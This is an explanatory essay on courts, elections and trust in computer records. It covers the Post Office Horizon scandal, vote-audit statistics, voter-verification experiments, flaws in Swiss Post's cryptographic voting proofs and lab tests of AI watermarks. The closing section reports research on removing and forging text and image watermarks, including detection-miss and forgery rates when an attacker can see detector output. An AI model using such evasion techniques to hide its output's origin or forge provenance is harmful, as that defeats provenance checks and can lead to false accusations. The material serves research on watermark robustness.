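In about 1999 the Post Office introduced in all its branches an electronic till and accounting system called Horizon, with support from the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run most branches under contract, entered each sale, deposit and delivery of cash, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, for theft, fraud or false accounting.

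Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software, and Parliament quashed hundreds of those convictions by statute in 2024. Horizon was the branches' accounting system, not a check added to some other record, so the scandal provides little evidence about whether signatures or watermarks make disputes harder. It is much better evidence about what happens when courts trust a computer record and the accused cannot inspect the system behind it.

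Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 and represented himself against the Post Office in the High Court. He lost in 2007 and had to pay costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. Few published cases give such an exact figure for the cost of a dispute like this.

### What the audit data could show

Fujitsu kept a central archive of branch transactions. When it stored a file, it calculated a checksum, a short number that changes if the contents change, and it recalculated this number when somebody retrieved the file. If the two numbers matched, that was good evidence that the file had not changed in the archive, but no evidence that Horizon had recorded the transactions correctly.

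In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record £8,000 in cash. The screen froze and Horizon recorded the amount four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. An archive could preserve all four entries perfectly, and every checksum would match, even though three of the entries were wrong.

A checksum also doesn't expose remote changes made before the archive receives the data. Fujitsu's engineers could insert transactions into branch accounts, some of which could look as if they came from the branch's own counter. If an engineer inserted one before the archive stored the file, the checksum would cover the false entry along with the real ones. To find it, an investigator would need a separate record of who had accessed the system and what they did there, and Fujitsu controlled any such record.

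A group of 555 subpostmasters brought these questions to the High Court. According to a summary among the papers of the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the issues included whether Horizon's faults could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, how accurate its data was and who had remote access. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), barristers at the chambers of the claimants' lead counsel, stress how much depended on careful expert and factual evidence.

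That evidence was expensive. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on the claimants' legal fees and payments to the investors who had funded the case. The remaining £12 million or so came to a little over £20,000 per claimant. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had itself spent more than £100 million of public money "to defend the indefensible" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

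Divided equally among the 555 claimants, £46 million is about £83,000 each, more than three times the sum Castleton was disputing. But a subpostmaster acting alone could not have bought the same evidence for £83,000, because most of the work of examining Horizon would have been the same for a single claimant.

### The repeal of section 69

Until 2000, anyone using a computer document as evidence in an English criminal trial had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

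The Law Commission, the official law reform body, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed two years later. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts this simply as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

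This resembles, in form, the Californian approach to electronic signatures, in which fairly weak evidence puts the burden back on the company. But someone who denies signing can testify directly about what they did. A subpostmaster could testify only that money appeared to be missing and that she had not taken it, which did not identify any fault in Horizon. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants, and argues that the change in the law and the scandal became "inextricably linked".

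The link between the presumption and the convictions may be weaker than that. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Judges and juries could have trusted Horizon without it. Section 69 was also easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly. A Post Office manager who sincerely believed in Horizon might well have satisfied a court in the same way.

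The presumption probably did more damage through its underlying assumption that a generally reliable system is reliable in the case before the court. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches, and in one year 90 of them have large shortfalls, 60 caused by dishonest staff and 30 by software faults. The software caused no large shortfall at 99.7 per cent of branches, yet a third of the subpostmasters with large shortfalls are innocent. A prosecutor who starts from the shortfalls will therefore encounter innocent subpostmasters far more often than the 99.7 per cent figure suggests.

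### The case for keeping the presumption

Computer evidence now appears in most kinds of prosecution, so section 69 would cover far more today than it did in 1984. The Ministry of Justice observed that, if Parliament reinstated it, courts might have to apply it to text messages, email chains and social media posts as well as to banks' accounting software. Some offences, such as driving offences, also involve very large numbers of similar cases. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry feared these cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove in each one that every device worked.

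This is a real burden, and part of it would fall on defendants, who would wait longer for trial even though most of them do not dispute the computer evidence. But Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, was unimpressed when ministers repeated the argument. In a speech that Parallel Parliament reproduces, she asked how computer evidence could remain "above the law" if it was going to be so pervasive.

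Other countries offer some evidence that stricter rules are workable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, told the Lords that, according to a letter from the minister, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He said their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. A summary in a minister's letter can't establish how strictly those courts apply their rules, but it weakens the argument that any change would be unworkable.

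### Proposals to replace it

During debates on the Victims and Courts Bill in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to bring back section 69. By March she had proposed a narrower one. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

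The second version deals with the volume problem fairly well, since a motorist who accepts the speed reading would not trigger an inquiry into the camera. But a defendant would still need some basis for a challenge. In the March debate, Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament). The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), which the ministry had requested, warned that judges often refuse to order disclosure when computer evidence is in dispute. Abolishing the presumption without improving disclosure would leave many defendants no better able to challenge computer evidence.

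The Ministry of Justice preferred to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs like Horizon and automated fraud or plagiarism detectors. It envisaged leaving out material that a device merely records, such as photographs and messages.

It also put breathalyser readouts in the second category, which is odd, because a breathalyser calculates a result that the driver cannot check. The exemption may still have a good practical reason. The Home Office has to approve the models that police use for evidence. Experts can therefore test each model once instead of retesting it for thousands of court cases, whereas Horizon had no comparable approval.

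### The position in late 2026

The ministry's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". By then Keir Starmer's government, which had issued the call, had left office. Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments after ministers indicated that they preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and by 1 May 2026 the bill had become law without either amendment.

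The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, considered a draft on the same day. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* refer to the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The amendments would encourage compliance with existing hearsay conditions, including one that requires proof that information a person supplied was accurate when a machine's output depends on it. That condition would not have helped much in Dalmellington, where the person entered the right amount and the software repeated it.

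The committee's June rules left the hearsay provisions unchanged. The presumption was therefore still in place after a call for evidence and two attempts at legislation, despite wide agreement that Horizon had shown its dangers.

### Proposed US Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party could try to avoid this requirement by offering an AI system's output without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would prevent this by applying the same standards to machine output whenever they would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments.

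The draft attracted more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many critics said it was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. That somewhat overstates the problem, because the draft applied only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. But lawyers would still have had to argue about which outputs those were, which also costs money.

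In June 2026 the committee that oversees all the federal rules declined to advance the proposal and sent it back for revision and further study, along with the separate question of deepfakes, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled a conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

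Rule 707 might not have helped a subpostmaster. Horizon's balances were bookkeeping, so a court could easily have treated them as ordinary business records instead of expert opinion. The rule is better suited to AI systems that draw conclusions, such as a program that estimates whether two recordings contain the same voice. Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) records that the state's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March 2026. Utah's courts may have some experience of such a rule well before the federal committees decide whether they want one.

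## Audits and examinations of voting systems

It is risky to presume that a computer worked properly in an election. Because ballots are secret, voters have no individual record to compare with the official count, and nobody can correct the count by asking them afterwards how they voted. A losing candidate may have only days to object. Computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to check a result without trusting the software that produced it.

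### Software independence

In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of the US standards agency NIST, call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed software fault cannot cause an "undetectable change or error" in the result. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails this test, because a recount would read the same memory. A system in which voters mark paper ballots with a pen passes, even if a scanner counts them, because people can recount the paper by hand.

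In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) considered it effectively impossible, with the money available for elections, to show that complex voting software contains no error that could change a result. Checking the result is easier. He proposed a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace any of the software. If the adversary could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. He also distinguished weak software independence, which only exposes the error, from strong software independence, which also lets officials correct the outcome without rerunning the election.

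The difficulty with Rivest's definition of software independence is the word "undetectable". His examples included the ballot-marking device, a touchscreen computer that prints the voter's choices on a paper ballot for the voter to take to a scanner. He counted it as software independent because he assumed that enough voters would read the printout and notice a wrong name. His definition required only that they could detect and report the problem, even if they had no tangible proof.

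### Contestable and defensible systems

In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) examine what happens after a voter reports a wrong printout. If a voter touches candidate A's name and the printout shows candidate B, she knows that something went wrong, but nobody else saw where she touched the screen, because her vote is secret. A poll worker cannot tell whether the machine changed her vote, the voter made a mistake or she is lying. Like the workers in *Aerotek v. Boyd*, she has only her word against a computer record, but in her case no forensic test could establish what she touched.

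Appel and colleagues therefore define two further properties. A system is contestable if, whenever a software fault makes the outcome wrong, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. One voter's word is not public evidence. A system is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence of that, despite any malfunctions. Without defensibility, anyone can claim that the machines produced a false result, and honest officials cannot prove otherwise.

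A voting system can have one of these properties without clearly having the other. Prêt à Voter, a cryptographic design, lets voters help test blank ballots for tampering. Appel and colleagues think it could be made contestable, though with difficulty. But if the test exposed tampering, no recount could reliably reconstruct the true result.

Appel and colleagues conclude that pen-marked paper ballots are the only practical technology that meets both tests, provided that officials keep the ballots secure and audit them, and that ballot-marking devices meet neither. Relying on pen-marked ballots creates a problem for voters who cannot use a pen. CDT (2022), a US digital rights group, notes that federal law requires private and independent voting, and that some advocacy organisations see the devices as a way to provide it. Appel and colleagues object to the devices only for voters who can mark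 a ballot by hand.

### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly chosen paper ballots. It continues until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until people have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. With a limit of 5 per cent, if the reported winner actually lost, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count that corrects the result. This does not mean that any announced winner has a 5 per cent chance of having lost.

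Officials first set the risk limit, preferably in law, so that nobody can relax the scrutiny of a particular contest. They then check that the paper ballots are complete and have been properly guarded, and draw up a manifest listing the ballot containers and the number of ballots in each. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020) includes the manifest and the chain of custody among the requirements for every method it compares.

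The selection of ballots to examine must be unpredictable, or a cheat could tamper only with the others. In Colorado, officials roll a ten-sided die 20 times at a public ceremony and feed the digits into a published algorithm, so anyone can recompute which ballots should be examined. People then fetch those ballots, read them by eye and work out whether the evidence is strong enough to stop the audit.

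The simplest kind of risk-limiting audit is ballot polling, which uses only the votes on the sampled paper ballots and the announced totals. Suppose the reported result between two candidates is 55 to 45 per cent. In the method described in *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019), auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each sampled ballot that favours the reported winner and by 0.9 for each that favours the loser, and they stop when it reaches 20. If the election was really a tie, the multipliers average exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, which is the 5 per cent risk limit.

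If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of

$$0.55\ln(1.1) + 0.45\ln(0.9) \approx 0.00501$$

per ballot. It has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 2.996$, which takes about 598 ballots. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give a shortcut for the average sample, with $\alpha$ as the risk limit and $m$ as the margin:

$$\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2} = \frac{2 \times 2.996}{0.1^2} \approx 599.$$

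Both calculations give about 600. Officials should plan for more, because an unlucky sample makes the audit take longer. Ottoboni and colleagues estimate that a first sample of two to four times the average is needed for a 90 per cent chance of finishing without a second round. According to the online calculator *rlacalc*, one audit in a hundred takes more than four times the average.

A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots. For each ballot, the scanner must keep a record of how it read the votes, and auditors must be able to match that record to the piece of paper. They first check that the records add up to the announced result, then compare a random sample of records with the paper. Mohanty and colleagues reproduce the stopping rule that Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark published in 2012. If the auditors find no discrepancies, it reduces to

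$$n \geq \frac{2\gamma\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu} = \frac{2 \times 1.03905 \times 2.996}{0.1} \approx 62.3,$$

where $\mu$ is the margin as a share of all ballots and $\gamma$ is a constant that determines how many extra ballots a serious error will require. So about 62 ballots are enough, or strictly 63. Appel and colleagues use a rougher rule of 7 divided by the margin, which gives 70.

Errors make the audit longer. If the scanner recorded a blank ballot as a vote for the winner, the formula adds about 14 ballots to the sample. If it recorded a loser's vote as a vote for the winner, it adds about 68.

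The difference between the methods grows as the contest gets closer, because the polling sample depends on the square of the margin:

| Margin | Ballot polling, average sample | Comparison with machine records, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 600 | about 62 |
| 5 points | about 2,400 | about 125 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | about 623 |

In a polling audit, nearly half of the sampled ballots count against a narrow winner even when the result is right, whereas in a comparison audit every ballot that matches its record supports the result, whichever candidate it favours.

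The work needed to check an election depends heavily on what data the voting system can export, which officials settle when they buy it. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculated that ONEAudit, a method he had developed, would have needed about 1,300. A fixed quota, which stays the same however close the contest is, avoids such calculations but gives weaker assurance. India's Election Commission decided to compare paper slips with electronic totals at 5 per cent of polling booths in each state assembly district, and Mohanty and colleagues objected that this could not provide strong evidence that the results were correct.

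### When the paper is wrong

A comparison audit assumes that a full hand count would reveal the true winner. Suppose 10,000 people vote on ballot-marking devices, and 5,200 choose candidate A and 4,800 choose B. Malicious software prints 400 of the A votes as votes for B. The paper now shows B ahead by 5,200 to 4,800, and the scanners count it correctly. A comparison audit of 156 ballots finds that every one matches its record and confirms B, as would a full hand count.

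Even if the auditors make no mistakes, a risk-limiting audit of unreliable paper cannot show that the record was right to begin with. It can show that nobody altered the record after it was made, as the checksums on the Post Office's Horizon data could. Mohanty and colleagues call such an audit "security theater".

Stark and Xie (2019) argue in *They may look and look, yet not see* that testing voting devices cannot reliably detect a problem large enough to change the outcome, whether officials enter known votes before the election or set some machines aside to test on the day. This is partly because voters can interact with a device in so many ways. Malicious software might also detect a test and work correctly only then, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests.

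That leaves voters to detect altered ballots. Appel and colleagues imagine devices that alter 5 per cent of ballots, in an election where 10 per cent of voters check carefully and half of those notice the error. One voter in 400 would ask for a new ballot, and the fraud would still move the margin by about 9.5 points. (They put it at 9.75, but by their own reasoning each corrected ballot restores two votes to the margin.) Officials would then have to decide how to respond to the complaints. If complaints at that rate were enough to void an election, a few voters could void any election by lying. An investigation might find malicious software, but finding none would not prove that the machines had recorded votes correctly.

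### Whether voters notice altered ballots

The 10 per cent in that example was an assumption. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues ran an experiment to measure how many voters notice an altered printout, described in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* The manufacturer ES&S did not supply any machines despite six months of requests, so the researchers bought used ones on eBay and modified them to print ballots. In July and September 2019, they set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 241 people voted on 13 contests from the city's real 2018 ballot. The researchers told participants the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. The software changed one contest on every printout.

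Some participants received no prompting, while others saw a sign, heard a reminder or carried a list of candidates to vote for.

| What participants were given | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| A statement at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
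| A question at the scanner about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| A list of candidates, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates, and the question | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

Without prompting, only 6 of the 91 participants reported the error. The sign had no measurable effect. The best result is impressive, but it comes from 21 people who were told to vote for candidates the researchers had chosen at random. They may have checked carefully because the names were unfamiliar and they wanted to follow instructions. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that voters bring their own lists, but acknowledge that they did not test this.

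The exit survey also gives some direct evidence of false confidence. Twelve participants wrote that the paper trail reassured them or that they would be comfortable voting only on paper. Nine of them had not noticed that their own paper was wrong. Others noticed the error but blamed themselves. One thought they might have voted for a member of Congress and forgotten.

Bernhard and colleagues then worked out how many complaints an attack would cause. If $d$ is the share of altered ballots that voters detect and correct, an attacker who needs to overcome a margin $m$ must alter at least $m/(2(1-d))$ of the ballots, because each uncorrected change moves the margin by two votes. The share of all voters who complain is then

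$$\frac{m\,d}{2(1-d)}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 per cent and the unprompted detection rate of 6.6 per cent, about one voter in 5,700 would complain. For 1 per cent of voters to complain, the detection rate would have to exceed 80 per cent. A much lower rate is enough when few people use the devices, because the attacker then has to alter a larger share of their ballots. In Maryland, where 1.8 per cent of voters used them, 1 per cent of device users would complain if the detection rate were 6.7 per cent.

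Later experiments have helped explain the low rates. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, recruited 108 people in Houston and altered the printouts in much the same way. Overall, 17.6 per cent noticed. Most of the others missed the errors because they never looked at the printout. Only 25 people looked, and 19 of them found an error. Reminders on the screen and from staff raised the share who looked from 2 to 44 per cent. The 25 who looked had chosen to, however, so they may have been more careful than the rest.

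In a follow-up study, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) removed that choice by telling all 64 participants to compare the printout with their list and mark any differences. Participants made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. Most of those contests were unaltered and therefore easy, but participants missed only three of the contests the software had changed, which numbered about 224 if the groups were of equal size. The check took an average of 57 seconds for a ballot with five contests and almost four minutes for one with 40.

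Real voters seem to spend much less time checking their printouts. In *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, Appel describes how DeMillo and others watched a polling place in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, during a May 2018 primary. About half of the voters did not look at their printout, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, although the ballot had at least 18 choices. The Houston participants also had a list in hand and knew there might be errors.

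*E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) tested whether people noticed that a registration kiosk for online voting was misbehaving. In a group given no security instruction, 10 per cent reported the problem to staff, compared with 47 per cent in a group that received it. Instruction helped, but more than half of the instructed group still did not report the problem.

Defenders of the devices answer that not every voter has to notice an attack. Kortum and colleagues cite the computer scientist Dan Wallach, who argued that one alert voter in a precinct is enough for officials to isolate a machine and examine it. This is a fair point about large elections, since even one complaint per 5,700 voters would add up to about 175 in a state with a million voters. But officials would have to separate those complaints from those of voters who had touched the wrong name, and even if they found malicious software,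 they would not know who had won.

Georgia, which gives the devices to nearly all in-person voters, commissioned its own study. Researchers from the University of Georgia watched voters during the November 2020 election and found that most looked at their printouts, though only about half did so for more than a moment. That is better than in Ann Arbor, but voters can't check much in a glance, since careful participants needed almost a minute to check five contests.

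### Ballots read from barcodes

Many ballot-marking devices print each voter's choices both as names and as a barcode or QR code, and the scanner counts only the code. A voter who checks every name therefore hasn't checked the part of the ballot that the scanner counts.

An audit can deal with much of this weakness. If the names are right and the code is wrong, people who read the names in a risk-limiting audit will probably discover that the count is wrong. If the software changes both, the audit won't detect it, but it also wouldn't detect changed names on a ballot without a code. Banning codes therefore matters most for contests that nobody audits.

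American policy has nevertheless concentrated on barcodes and QR codes. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Election Assistance Commission to amend its voluntary federal guidelines for voting systems so that systems would not count votes from barcodes or QR codes, with an exception for voters with disabilities. Federal courts blocked other parts of the order, ruling that the Constitution leaves election regulation to the states and Congress. A 2024 Georgia law barred officials from counting votes from QR codes after 1 July 2026.

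Voters and an advocacy group had also sued in 2017 over Georgia's earlier, paperless machines, and they later extended the case to the new devices. In March 2025, Judge Amy Totenberg dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not shown a personal injury that would entitle them to sue, though she acknowledged that their security concerns were substantial. After more than seven years, several expert reports and a trial, the court had not decided whether the system was secure enough.

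### The German requirement

About two million Germans voted on paperless machines in the 2005 federal election. Two voters, the physicist Ulrich Wiesner and his father Joachim, a political scientist, objected that nobody could check what the machines had done. In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that elections must be public, and that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special expert knowledge. It found the rules that had allowed the machines unconstitutional, but let the election result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had malfunctioned.

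The Wiesners won because they had no way to find out whether a machine had failed, and they did not have to prove that one had. By contrast, subpostmasters had to find evidence of faults in a system they could not inspect. The court in the Wiesners' case also held that official tests and certificates could not make up for citizens' inability to check for themselves. It did not rule out electronic voting with a second record that people can read, such as paper.

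One objection is that the standard overstates how well citizens can check a paper vote. Few citizens ever watch a count, and one who does sees a single polling station and has to trust strangers about the others. The court itself accepted postal voting, in which nobody can watch the voter mark the ballot, because it enables more people to take part. But any citizen who doubts the count can still go and watch without hiring anyone, which keeps the result easy to contest even if hardly anybody does so.

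The standard is harder to apply to statistical audits. Most citizens could not prove that 62 ballots are enough, but they can watch the dice, see the ballots come out of the box and read the votes. Mohanty and colleagues point out that the arithmetic needs only pencil and paper. Someone who distrusts the statistics can also demand a full hand count, which everyone understands. Under a reasonable reading of "essential steps", these audits might therefore be acceptable as an addition to a count that people can watch, but perhaps not as a replacement for it.

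Cryptographers have the strongest complaint about the German standard, which may exclude end-to-end verifiable systems because so few people can follow the proofs they rely on. In such a system, a voter can check that her encrypted vote is in the published list, and anyone can check a mathematical proof that the authorities counted the list correctly. In principle, this gives each voter more evidence than a paper count does, since she cannot follow her own paper ballot once it is in the box. But a Swiss system showed that the court's caution was reasonable.

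### The Swiss Post system

In 2019, Swiss Post was preparing to offer a new internet voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. After voting closed, a series of servers would shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody could link them to voters, and then decrypt them. Each server would publish a proof that it had not added, removed or changed a vote. Swiss rules required the source code to be public, and Swiss Post released it that February, shortly before inviting hackers to attack the system for prize money.

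In March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported a flaw in the shuffle proof. Someone who controlled a server could have replaced valid votes and still produced a proof that passed the check. Two other teams independently found the same flaw. Lewis and her colleagues then found a flaw in the proof of correct decryption. A cheating authority could have used it to make valid votes unreadable without failing verification. There are no reports of anyone using either flaw in an election.

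Swiss Post replied that an attacker would have needed control of its secured systems and help from several insiders. This was true, but the proofs were supposed to remove the need to trust those insiders. Swiss Post also said that expert reviewers had identified the first error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Until publication two years later, the public had no way to discover that the flaw was still there.

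The code also helped voters in New South Wales, which was using a related Scytl system, iVote, in a state election that same month. The state's electoral commission confirmed that the shuffle flaw affected iVote, said that an attacker would need access to a machine that was not connected to the internet, and had Scytl supply a correction. It said that the decryption flaw was not relevant. Long after the election, once the commission had made the iVote code available, Teague examined it and showed that iVote's decryption proof could also be faked.

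Swiss Post withdrew its existing system too, after researchers found a problem in the part that let voters check their votes. It took over development from Scytl, published new code and set up a standing reward programme for people who find faults. Some cantons resumed trials in June 2023.

Making the code public let any competent cryptographer join what had been a dispute between Swiss Post and its contractor. This was a great improvement, and it probably prevented a defective proof from going into use. But only experts could assess the dispute, so a Swiss voter who read in February that the count would be mathematically proven, and in March that the proof could be faked, had to rely on other people's judgement both times.

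### The cryptographers' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios, an end-to-end verifiable online voting system. For its 2025 election, it divided the decryption key among three trustees and required all three parts to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could collude to read members' votes. After voting ended on 16 November, the result could not be decrypted because one trustee had irretrievably lost his part of the key. The association described the loss as an honest mistake.

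Members could still verify that their encrypted ballots were on the list, but nobody could find out who had won. The association cancelled the election and held a new one from 21 November to 20 December. Rivest's strong form of software independence is meant to avoid such reruns, although the failure here was human and the software had worked as designed.

For the new election, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. If each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing a key, requiring all three keys gives a 5.9 per cent chance of a result that nobody can read, while requiring two reduces it to about 0.1 per cent. But members must then trust that no two trustees will secretly combine their keys to read individual votes.

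## Laboratory tests of AI watermarks

Many AI watermarks also depend on a secret key that usually only the AI company has. When a university suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay and the student denies it, they may argue about a test that neither can examine. Researchers have measured how often such tests fail, mostly by attacking watermarks that they set up themselves.

### How a detector reaches its verdict

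A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple way to watermark the text it produces. The software uses a secret key and the preceding token to select part of the vocabulary, then makes the model more likely to choose its next token from that part. The selection changes at every step, so a word can be favoured in one sentence and not in the next. Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were favoured at each step and count how many appear in the text.

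Suppose half the vocabulary is favoured at each step. Someone who writes 200 tokens without the model will use about 100 favoured ones by chance. For $n$ tokens, of which $G$ are favoured, the detector calculates

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}},$$

which is how far the count exceeds chance, in standard deviations. With 200 tokens, one standard deviation is about 7. A detector that flags every text with at least 117 favoured tokens will flag just under 1 per cent of unmarked texts. Raising the threshold to 123 brings this below 0.1 per cent.

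If 65 per cent of the tokens in marked text are favoured, a 200-token passage will have about 130 of them, well above either threshold. A 20-token passage will have about 13 but needs 18 to reach the 0.1 per cent standard, so the detector will nearly always miss it.

Editing quickly weakens the evidence. If someone changes a random quarter of the 200 tokens, only about 56 per cent keep their mark, because a token keeps its mark only if both it and the one before it are unchanged. The expected count falls from 130 to about 117, and the detector misses roughly half of such texts even at the lower threshold.

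Newer methods interfere less with the model's choices. Anthropic's model Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the key only settles choices that the model would otherwise have made at random, such as whether to call the weather "overcast" or "grey". The detector still adds up many small pieces of evidence, and it finds few where the model had little choice. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay of the same length.

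Image detectors usually have no list of choices to count. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google had used to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished image. A second learns to recognise the pattern, even after changes such as cropping, compression or a photo filter. This second network produces a score, and engineers choose the threshold for calling an image marked after training, by running the detector on images.

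The false-positive rate of a text detector can be calculated largely from probability, whereas Google measures the rate of its image detector on large collections of unmarked images. Gowal and colleagues avoid calculating it from assumptions about the detector's scores because that had proved misleading in earlier work. But a measured rate is reliable only for the kinds of images that the collections represent well. A person who disputes a flag on an unusual image, such as a scanned drawing, could reasonably ask how many scanned drawings the collections included.

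### Removing a mark

A watermark fails when it disappears, when someone forges it on content that the model did not produce, or when the detector flags unmarked content by chance. A missing mark mainly harms people who want to identify AI output. Forgeries and chance matches are more dangerous for individuals because either can lead to a false accusation.

Early research focused on removal. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it. They assumed that the attacker can tell whether an altered output is still a good answer, and can make small changes that often keep it good. They also assumed that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other. The attacker does not need to know the key or how the watermark works.

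The proof relies on the detector's low false-positive rate. After enough changes, the output is in effect another good answer, unrelated to the original, so a detector that rarely flags unmarked answers will rarely flag it.

This is a strong result about determined attackers, but it does not rule out watermarks that survive ordinary editing. Its assumptions may also fail in practice. For example, someone who asks a model for a legal argument because they cannot write one may not notice when an alteration ruins it.

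A competition at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI research conference, tested whether teams could remove watermarks from images. The winning team reported removing 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with negligible damage to the images. By then, it was clear that skilled attackers could defeat many published watermarks, but it was unclear how much a publicly available detector would help them.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured this at Meta and the University of Maryland. They had an open model answer 1,000 everyday questions, with an average length of about 360 tokens, and set the detector's false-positive rate at 0.1 per cent. They then attacked four versions of two watermarks, one of them the Maryland design. For the forgery tests they used 1,000 answers that people had written on Reddit. The ranges cover all four versions:

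| What the attacker could see | Detector missed the mark after a full rewrite | Detector missed the mark after changes to 10% of the text | Forgery succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 2–34% | under 0.5% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 81–99% | 2–40% | about 1% or less |
| A score for every token | over 99% | 16–99% | 1–79% |

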